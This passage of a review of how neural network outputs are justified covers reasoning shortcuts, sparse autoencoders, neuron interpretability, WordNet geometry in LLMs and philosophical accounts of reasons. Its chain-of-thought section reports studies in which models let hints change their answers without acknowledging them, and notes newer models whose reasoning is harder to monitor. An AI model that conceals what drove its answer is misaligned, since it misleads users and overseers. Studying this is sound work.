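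Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. One program estimates how many shortcuts a set of rules allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of "red light" and "pedestrian". Its method checks whether any exist and adds constraints until none are left. This is attractive for ontologies because they often contain further axioms that could break a symmetry. But some rules can't take further constraints. The definition of XOR, for example, can't be amended to give 0 and 1 different roles.

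If a shortcut is unavoidable, the model can at least be uncertain about the affected concepts. For a picture of 1 and 0 in the XOR task, it should assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both produce the right output. Most models can't represent this because they keep a separate probability for each digit. If each digit has a 0.5 probability of being 1, all four readings get a probability of 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which produce the wrong output.

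A method called bears addresses this by training 5 to 10 concept networks, encouraging them to find different shortcuts, and averaging their predictions. For the driving task, the networks' predictions should differ on red lights and pedestrians and agree on green lights. As Marconato and colleagues report in their overview, bears made models considerably better at flagging unreliable concepts, and a 2026 method, NeSyDM, matches or improves on it with a single network. The concepts are no more accurate, but users and developers can see which premises to distrust and which concepts to label first. When the digits in the two-digit XOR are read separately, one labelled digit would in principle rule out the swap.

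In bottleneck models that learn their final stage, the rules can be wrong as well as the concepts. The overview describes a model trained to detect whether the sum of two digits is odd, using every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. If even is coded as 0 and odd as 1, subtracting the second value from the first gives the right answer for all the training pairs, but −1 for the missing one. Concept labels don't reliably prevent this, because the rule can be wrong even when every concept is correct. A bottleneck makes such a mistake easier to find, though, since a developer can enter the missing combination by hand and read the output.

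## Concepts and stated reasons in large language models

A concept bottleneck works only if the developer can list the concepts in advance. A large language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training text covers almost everything people write about, so nobody can list its concepts in advance. Researchers first have to find out which concepts the model represents, and then whether those match anything in an existing ontology. The model can also write reasons for its answers, which a reader can check without looking at the activations.

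### Sparse autoencoders

For several years most interpretability researchers thought single neurons were the wrong place to look for concepts. The usual reason, given by Anthropic (2023), was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions.

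Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose three concepts have the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

and the activations are z = (−1, 1.74). Multiplying z by each direction gives −1, about 2 and about −1. If negative results count as zero, only the second concept is present, with a strength of 2. Two neurons can therefore hold three concepts, provided that few are present at once. With all three present at equal strength, the activations cancel to (0, 0).

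A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions without labels. It turns the activations z into a much longer list of numbers s, and then tries to rebuild z from s:

s = max(0, Wz + b)

ẑ = Vs + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries of s at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope it corresponds to one concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and found that people could interpret many of the features.

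The features come without names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what they share. This method has much the same weaknesses as labelling neurons by concept induction.

### Matching features to a vocabulary

With annotated data, a program can compare features with concepts that people have already defined. A common score is F1, which combines precision P (how often the concept is present when the feature is active) and recall R (how often the feature is active when the concept is present):

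F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a text contains 300 animal words, and a feature is active on 100 words, 90 of which name animals. For the concept "animal", the feature's precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.45. The feature may be a poor detector for "animal" or an excellent one for "dog", and scores from a vocabulary without "dog" would not distinguish the two cases.

Chance matches are a bigger problem. Matching 34 million features against a thousand concepts takes 34 billion comparisons, and some will look impressive whatever the features represent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions because it did not correct for the number of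 comparisons. Méloux and colleagues cite reports that sparse autoencoders and concept detectors can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A random network preserves some of the structure in its input, so an autoencoder can find "animal" in a network that has learned nothing about animals.

Anyone who matches features to an ontology should therefore test the matches on new text and, as with causal abstraction, compare the results with those from an untrained network.

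Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has also cooled for practical reasons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for them on practical tasks. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could measure progress on. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has made a similar move away from decomposing whole models into components. Two of the groups best placed to use sparse autoencoder features have decided to put their effort elsewhere, although these decisions about priorities don't show that the features are meaningless.

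### WordNet in a model's word vectors

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the vocabulary instead. It uses WordNet, a database that records which English words name kinds of other things. For example, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. In the notation of the train ontology, these are axioms such as Mammal ⊑ Animal, without the "has" relations.

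The last step of a language model takes the dot product of its activations ℓ with a vector g(y) for every token y. The larger ℓ · g(y) is, the more likely the model is to produce y next. Park and colleagues look for an "animal" vector that, when added to ℓ, raises the probability of animal words without changing the relative odds of any two of them. A vector that also favoured "dog" over "cat" would represent something more specific than "animal". So, up to a choice of origin, the dot product of the "animal" vector with g(y) must be the same positive number for every animal word and zero for every other word.

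From this requirement they prove that a general concept's vector is at right angles to the difference between a more specific concept and the general one. For example, let

animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), bird = (1, 0, 1)

Then mammal − animal = (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to animal. The vectors for mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share the animal part.

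Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in the open models Gemma and LLaMA-3. They estimated each vector from 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the rest. The held-out words' products with the concept vector were near the predicted value, while random words' products were near zero. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words' products fell to near zero too.

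They also added the vector for a general contrast, such as "animal rather than plant", and measured how the log-odds between pairs of words changed:

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | More specific contrast | Change for the specific contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.13 | Mammal → reptile | −0.06 (standard deviation 1.22) |
| Fluid → solid | 9.83 | Crystal → food | 0.38 (1.54) |
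| Scientist → contestant | 14.42 | Athlete → player | −0.15 (1.14) |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The odds of a reptile over a mammal hardly change on average, but the standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs shift by a factor of about three.

This intervention changes only the final step. The change in log-odds depends on the concept's vector and the two word vectors, and is the same whatever text the model has read. The result therefore provides a lot of information about how the model's vocabulary is arranged, but no evidence about whether the model uses "animal" as an intermediate step in reaching an answer.

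*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argued that these right angles appear almost everywhere, even between concepts that have no hierarchy, such as sadness and joy, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Park accepted that the first version had too few baselines and added several. The right angles disappeared when the parent concept was chosen at random, so high dimension alone does not produce them. They remained when the words were shuffled, which seemed to count against the theory, but Park traced this to overlap between the word lists. A shuffled list such as "dog, sandwich, running" is still contained in a longer list, just as the mammals are contained in the animals. When the researchers drew a separate 70% sample for each concept, the right angles disappeared from the shuffled lists but remained in the real ones. For sadness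 and joy, Park calculated a cosine of 0.68, where a right angle would give 0.

The hierarchy therefore seems to be real, but it may arise from simple word statistics. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near one another. The paper predicts that the main directions of variation separate broad branches of WordNet first and finer ones later. It finds this pattern in both large language models and word2vec, a much simpler word-vector method. The pattern does not require exact right angles. If counting neighbouring words is enough to produce the hierarchy, finding it in a model is weak evidence that the model reasons with it.

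*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) works in the other direction, from the model to the ontology. It uses a model's vectors to infer which concepts are kinds of others, and recovers WordNet's relations with an F1 of up to 77.1 out of 100. For the concept that covers both "dog" and "wolf", the method returns terms such as "predator", which is a sensible generalisation but not the taxonomic term, "canine". An ontology engineer could use such output as suggestions but would have to check each one.

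Park and colleagues' method covers only concepts whose members are single tokens, and only the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the work to inner layers and to names such as Babe Ruth, by learning a map from the representation of "Babe Ruth" in an earlier layer to that of "baseball player" in a later one. The paper distinguishes between testing whether an edit can change the parent concept and the more demanding test of whether the edit fits the rest of the hierarchy. An edit that makes a model treat Babe Ruth as a violinist, for example, should also make it treat him as a musician. The type A train network failed a similar test, since injecting a passenger car into an empty train did not stop the network from treating the train as empty.

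### The case for single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds, but their neurons did not mix unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

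For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference is due partly to better models and tools and partly, as Cammarata acknowledges, to the definition of "one job". One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". A person can see how these are related, but no ontology is likely to have a concept for them.

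*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Researchers have since tested some of it more carefully. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A judge with the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is fairly easy with random text, and for a neuron described as "Colorado", passages about Utah would be a better test. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description,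 which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact stored in the model usually takes many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

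One neuron in Llama 3.1 makes the word "John" more likely both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the same thing each time, so it is not polysemantic by this measure. But an ontology would have separate concepts for software and evangelists, and the neuron's activation does not show which one applies. A reasoner therefore can't use the activation as a fact, even though a researcher can clearly understand what the neuron does.

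Before Goodfire's work, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error, and found a problem with scale. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the number needed still grew. Even if every neuron has a clear description, a full account of one predicted word gets longer as models grow.

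Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that concepts overlap in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. If so, each camp is right about part of the network, and researchers would still need detectors or autoencoders for the residual stream.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally outperformed keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So for justifying outputs, an ordinary concept detector is probably still the best source of facts if an ontology already names the concept and someone can label examples. Neurons and autoencoder features are more useful for finding what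 nobody thought to label, such as the type of scanner in the X-ray example.

### Reasons the model writes itself

Many language models now write out a long line of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a justification, and often a good one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether such reasoning mentions something known to have changed the answer. The experiment used 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 of them from 57 academic subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. It went like this:

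1. Put the question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the same question again with a hint that points to a particular answer. There were six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, information hidden in metadata, and material that the model should not have had.
3. If the hint changed the answer, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. In these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Earlier tests cited by Young had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Acknowledgment was least common for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or authority (53.9%).

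The exact percentages are unreliable because they depend on how the cases are judged. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The basic finding still holds, since every method found many cases in which the hint changed the answer and the reasoning did not acknowledge it.

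Users often see only a model's final answer and a brief explanation, not its longer reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer, a share that ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In 11.8% of cases, such words appeared in neither.

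Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The data could also be explained by final answers being summaries, which leave most things out. Keywords show only that the reasoning mentioned the professor, not that it gave the professor as the reason.

*Lie to Me* and similar experiments count reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this, because reasoning can leave out the hint and still describe steps that led to the answer. For example, the professor's opinion may have made the model consider option C more carefully, and the considerations it then wrote down may have decided the answer. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but someone relying on the answer would still want to know that the model had answered differently without the professor's opinion.

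Newer models may write down less of what they compute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found intermediate reasoning in models' activations that did not appear in their output. Their method identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. Researchers could use such a method to check whether a concept in the written reason was also present in the activations, but testing whether the answer depended on that concept would still require an intervention.

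### Checking a written reason against an ontology

An ontology can catch some bad written reasons. Suppose a language model reads a description of a short train with two freight wagons, and the prompt adds that a professor thinks the train is type B. The model answers "type B" and explains that the train is long and carries freight, and that long freight trains are type B. Someone translates this explanation into facts and axioms and runs a reasoner on them. The derivation is valid, but LongTrain(t) contradicts the description, so the reason fails. If the model had written that all freight trains are type B, the reason would also fail, because the ontology does not entail that.

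This is useful because a wrong answer can't pass if someone checks the derivation and every premise. In Young's second study, every hint that models followed led them to a wrong answer. A check against an adequate ontology would have exposed these errors, even if the checker didn't know about the hints. But the questions covered 57 subjects, and hardly any of those have an ontology detailed enough to determine the answer to an exam question.

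The translation is another weak point. People and language models both leave out obvious premises when they give reasons, so a step that doesn't follow may only be missing a premise. If a second language model does the translating, it may add the missing premise or correct a wrong step without marking the change.

Now suppose that the train really is long. The model wrongly answers "not type B" without the professor's opinion, but with it answers "type B" and gives the same reason as before. The reason passes the reasoner's check because every fact is now true, the axioms are sound and the conclusion follows. The reasoner cannot detect that the professor's opinion changed the answer, because the opinion appears in neither the description of the train nor the ontology. Detecting this requires deleting the opinion and asking again, or intervening on the activations.

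One way around the problem is to have the derivation produce the answer. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates the question into a program or a set of logical rules, and an ordinary solver then computes the answer. With an ontology, the model would only extract facts from the text, and the reasoner would derive the answer from them. The method is limited to questions that someone can express formally. The professor could also still influence the extraction step, since a model that defers to the professor could record a short train as long. But a person can check for that mistake by comparing the extracted facts with the description.

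## Reasons that produced a decision and reasons that support it

A language model can switch to the answer "type B" because a professor favoured it, and then write a sound argument that the train is type B. The professor's opinion explains the answer, and the argument supports it. Philosophers distinguished explaining an action from supporting it long before people sought reasons from computers.

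### Explanatory, motivating and normative reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* begins by distinguishing normative reasons from motivating reasons, a distinction most philosophers of action accept. A normative reason favours or justifies an action, roughly as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it. A motivating reason is something the person acting takes to favour the action, and that guides them in doing it.

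An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the difference with Galahad, who acts on false beliefs and crazy desires. We can explain what Galahad does by giving the reasons he thought he had, but nothing justifies it. Lancelot, in the same entry, campaigns to save the rainforest without really caring about it. There are good reasons to save it, but he doesn't act on them.

Explanatory reasons are a broader group, because they include anything that helped bring about a decision. A doctor may refuse a patient antibiotics both because the infection looks viral and because the doctor is impatient after a long shift. Both facts help explain the refusal, but the doctor would offer only the first to support it.

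A program's output also has explanatory reasons in this broader sense. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring program rejects. Nora wants a factual answer, not a "just-so story". Kasirzadeh traces the rejection from the labelled CVs through the learning process, the learned function and the measurements that represent Nora to the output for those measurements. The size of the training set can therefore help explain the rejection, though nobody would offer it as a ground for rejecting her.

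It is less clear that a network can have motivating reasons, since it presumably doesn't regard anything as counting in favour of anything else. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use the term more loosely, to mean information that plays the corresponding role in determining a system's output. Researchers look for this kind of explanatory reason when they inject "has a reinforced car" and check whether the output changes.

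### Having good grounds and using them

Epistemologists draw a parallel distinction between having good grounds for a belief (propositional justification) and holding the belief on those grounds (doxastic justification). Suppose a juror has heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty, but believes it because the defendant has a tattoo. The juror has propositional justification but lacks doxastic justification. The missing link between the evidence and the belief is called the basing relation. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, but on many accounts the evidence has to help cause or sustain the belief.

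A logical justification is like the evidence in this trial. It shows that the network's output follows from certain facts and axioms, but does not show whether the network used them to produce that output.

The person who reads the output also forms a belief. Suppose the network that diagnoses pneumonia partly from the type of scanner outputs "pneumonia, because there is fluid in the lung". A radiologist sees the fluid on the X-ray and accepts the diagnosis for that reason. This belief is well based even though the network's output was not. If the radiologist instead accepts the diagnosis without looking, the belief rests on the network and its detectors, so it matters much more whether they can be trusted.

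The basis of a belief can also determine whether it counts as knowledge. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) uses Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Somebody looks at a clock that stopped at 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14, which happens to be the right time. The belief is true and the person had good reason for it, but it is not knowledge, because the clock would have shown 8:14 at any other time.

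Many philosophers account for such cases with a safety condition. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in all similar situations in which the person would still hold it. Vandenburgh applies this condition to a Covid detector adapted from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues. The detector's X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, which also differed in the amount of space above the patients' shoulders, and the detector learned to use that space. Even if such a detector were usually right, a correct output would depend partly on how the patient happened to be positioned.

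### Reliability as a justification

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that people can be justified in believing an output without any account of how the algorithm reached it. The idea comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán's version, computational reliabilism, has two parts:

- A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it.
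- An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time.

"True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand. Durán also means a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, which is more than a good record so far. To judge whether an algorithm has this tendency, people rely on three groups of indicators:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy on new data, testing and error handling. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly validated software gave patients overdoses.
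- **Scientific practice** covers the expertise, concepts and theories built into the algorithm.
- **Social assessment** includes replication and debate. When a program called BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for Covid-19, other researchers warned that it could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The debate helped to establish when the proposal was acceptable.

Medicine already works this way to some extent. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Alex John London has made the same argument with aspirin and lithium. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that these are treatments, whereas a diagnosis is a decision. Doctors may not know how lithium works, but they can say why they prescribe it, for example because it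 has helped similar patients in trials. The reply is fair, but it concedes a lot to the reliabilist, because "it has helped similar patients" is itself an appeal to reliability.

Durán and Karin Jongsma have also argued that explanations lead to a regress. If we need a second program to explain the first, we have to know that the second describes the first correctly, which seems to require a third. Buijsman answers that some explanatory methods describe at least part of a network's behaviour correctly and need no further explanation. Mapping networks are a harder case because they are neural networks themselves. Testing them on labelled pictures can stop the regress, but then even somebody who wants to know how the main network works has to be a reliabilist about the mapping networks, accepting them because they are reliable.

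The hardest case for reliabilism, which Durán discusses at length, is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It had an AUC of 0.954, which is the probability that the network ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, which isn't quite the same. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network hadn't simply memorised the photographs.

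Durán denies that anybody would be justified in believing on this basis that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's two categories had no connection to research on either. This is surely right, but it's not obvious that a reliabilist can say so. If the scientific and social indicators are only evidence that an algorithm is usually right, then enough successful tests on new photographs should make up for their absence. If they are required however often the algorithm is right, then reliability alone doesn't justify believing its output. Durán seems to hold the second view, since he writes that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient.

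Vandenburgh objects that reliability can come from background statistics. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that never reports it is right 98% of the time. A reliabilist can answer that the program must also be reliable for patients who have the disease, and it is always wrong about them. A court case well known in the philosophical literature is a better example. A bus caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming the company would be right in most such cases, but few people think the statistic is enough to hold the company liable, because the statistic has no direct connection to this crash. Vandenburgh suspects that some accurate networks provide only this kind of evidence.

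### Knowing what moved the system

Baum and colleagues argue that someone who decides with the help of an AI system often needs to know the system's reasons to be responsible for the decision. In their example, Herbert is a human resources manager who has to shortlist three applicants. He puts April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale and her knowledge of a foreign language, but the system leaves her out. An organisation Herbert trusts has certified the system as reliable, but he knows such systems can have hidden biases.

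The system may be biased against April, who is a Black woman, or it may have noticed something that Herbert missed, for example that applicants with her combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell which is true, so either choice would be arbitrary. If he follows a biased recommendation, he discriminates against April without being able to know it, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the discrimination.

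Herbert could go by track records and trust whichever of them is more often right, and Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes helps. But the two records may be equally good, and it is hard to say what a good record would be in hiring, since nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

They also argue that a recommendation without reasons is pointless when the system agrees with Herbert, because he would have made the same choice anyway. This is a little too strong, since agreement from an accurate system should make him more confident, just as a second doctor's agreement would. Their argument about cases where the system disagrees with him doesn't depend on this claim.

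The proposal usefully distinguishes two ways Herbert may disagree with the system. He may dispute a fact, such as how much experience April has, or he may dispute what a fact supports. For example, suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit April. The system stops counting Yale in April's favour and counts the bribe against her, but Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

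A logical justification separates these questions by listing facts and axioms separately. But it can't easily show that one fact cancels another's support for a conclusion, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. If an axiom makes every Yale graduate a strong candidate, that conclusion still follows after we learn about the bribe, unless the exception was already written into the axiom. The logic also doesn't assign weights to reasons, which Baum and colleagues want explanations to include.

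Another argument for knowing what produced a system's decision concerns knowledge rather than responsibility. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system might be malfunctioning, the doctor cannot check its output, and a mistake would be serious. They argue that even with evidence that the system is reliable, the doctor's belief in the prediction could, from the doctor's perspective, easily be false. If the prediction is correct, the doctor therefore has a belief that is true by luck, not knowledge.

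A reliabilist might reply that doctors can't personally check most laboratory results either, yet we usually say they know those results. The argument therefore depends on a relevant difference between a blood test and a neural network. One plausible difference is that somebody in the laboratory understands how the test works and when it fails.

*Critical Engagement* (2026) adds a more practical benefit. If doctors can assess a model's reasons as they would a colleague's, they can also correct their own beliefs and get better at their work. This works only if the reasons are good or the doctors can recognise bad ones.

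Philosophers disagree about how closely the stated reasons must match what happened inside the system. Baum and colleagues rule out confabulations but accept approximations, since the reasons people give for their own actions also simplify a complicated process. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli accepts a looser match. He argues that a reason-style explanation will often be enough to assess a decision if it tracks the system's behaviour, even if it isn't faithful to the underlying computation. For example, it is easier to predict a chess computer's next move by treating the computer as a player who wants to win than by studying its circuits.

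On this view, the rules that Ferreira and colleagues induced for the train networks would be decent explanations, since they agreed with the networks on about 99% of pictures. But it is unclear which behaviour an explanation has to match, because two rules can agree on every ordinary picture, as the traffic-signal rules did, and differ on unusual ones. Agreement on one hospital's X-rays is not enough to show whether a diagnosis will still be right with another hospital's scanner.

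### Reasons that make the decision correct

Babic and colleagues think the search for motivating reasons is mostly a mistake. They distinguish explaining a decision, which requires the reasons that produced it, from justifying it, which requires only normative reasons. They argue that a reliable model can be trusted even if nobody can explain it, as long as people can justify its decisions.

One of their examples is a program that allocates donated organs. The fairness of the resulting distribution matters most, and a description of the program's calculations doesn't show whether it is fair. They also compare justification to an appeal in an American court. The appeal judges look for legal errors and ask whether the stated reasons are sound, rather than trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. Several sound arguments can support the same verdict.

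Babic and colleagues are particularly critical of methods such as LIME, which explains one output of a complicated model by fitting a simple linear model around it. If a bank's program refuses Steve a loan, LIME might show that a higher income would have changed the result. But the weights in the simple model would be different for another applicant, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. They conclude that such methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but provide normative reasons at most.

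Neural networks often rely on features that only correlate with what matters, so knowing which features produced a decision may not help someone judge it. Suppose a program recommends a low dose of a drug partly because of the patient's surname. Surnames correlate with ancestry, and ancestry with a gene variant that slows the breakdown of the drug. A doctor who learns only that the surname mattered may reject good advice, but one who is told about the gene variant can see why a low dose might be right and order a test.

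Baum and colleagues would presumably answer that the surname is useful information because it looks suspicious. In their example, Herbert begins to suspect discrimination when he sees that April's university, hobbies and postcode influenced the ranking. Both answers seem partly right. The doctor has a reason to check the advice after learning about the surname, and knows what to check after learning about the gene variant.

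Another example from Babic and colleagues may count against them. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating organs that penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Understanding this program would reduce people's trust in it, so understanding does not guarantee trust. But the lower trust is appropriate, and people reached it by learning what influenced the program's decisions. Somebody who read only a sound medical case for each allocation might never have learned about the cars.

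Robbins, whose work Buijsman also reviews, raises a different problem with asking for explanations. We can judge whether a network's reasons are acceptable only if we know which reasons are acceptable, and in that case we could program them directly instead of using a network. Buijsman replies that people can recognise a cat, or good driving, without being able to write down the rules.

This reply is weaker when there is an ontology, because the rules are already written down. If the concept detectors supply the facts and the axioms determine the answer, the reasoner could produce the output and the main network would only need to supply activations. Neuro-symbolic systems work roughly this way. The reason to keep the main network's own answer is that it may be more accurate than the detectors and axioms together. In that case, some of its correct outputs will have no correct justification.

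### Persuasive reasons for wrong outputs

If reasons don't have to match what moved the system, a program could produce a convincing case for whatever the system outputs, right or wrong. Whether such a case is worth anything to the reader depends on how often wrong outputs get one. In terms of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong),

odds after a convincing case = odds before × P(convincing case | right output) / P(convincing case | wrong output)

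Suppose a network is right 90% of the time, so the odds that an output is right are 9 to 1. If readers find the case convincing for 95% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, a convincing case raises the odds to about 14 to 1, or 93%. If they find the case convincing for only 5% of wrong outputs, it raises the odds to 171 to 1, or more than 99%. If they find every case equally convincing, the odds stay at 9 to 1, although readers may feel much more confident.

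Defenders of justifiability acknowledge this danger. Their main reply is that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a mistake, and people are usually better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at constructing a sound one. They also want justification to supplement reliability, not replace it.

A logical justification makes a mistake easier to find, since it can only be in a fact or an axiom. But readers still have to check the facts against the X-ray or the patient's records, because the detectors can repeat the main network's error.

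Checking single outputs can still miss unequal treatment. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 because the score is stated to be below a minimum of 700, but approves white applicants with scores of 660. Minimums of 700 and 650 may both be reasonable, so each decision looks acceptable on its own. A defender of justifiability would compare the stated reasons across many decisions.

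An ontology helps with that comparison because the same axioms apply to everybody. If the axioms require a score of 700, the reasoner will find no justification for the approvals at 660. But the auditor has to examine the approvals as well as the refusals, because an ontology with many sufficient grounds for refusal will supply a valid one for most refused applicants, including those the network refused because of race.

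### Four cases

The disagreements become clearer when one asks separately whether a concept drove the output and whether it supports it.

| Did the cited concept drive the output? | Does it support the output? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A network reports pneumonia because of fluid in the lung, and the justification cites the fluid. |
| Yes | No | A program ranks a patient low for extra care because of low expected costs, and the justification cites the costs. |
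| No | Yes | A network reports pneumonia because of the type of scanner. The justification cites fluid in the lung, which is really there. |
| No | No | A program refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The justification cites a missed payment, but the applicant never missed one. |

When the fluid both led the network to its diagnosis and supports that diagnosis, there is little to object to on any of the three views. A reliabilist would still ask how often the network is right, because fluid can have other causes, such as heart failure.

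The example of expected costs comes from a real program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them to measure medical need. Its cost predictions were accurate, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the same predicted cost, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients, and the program underestimated their need.

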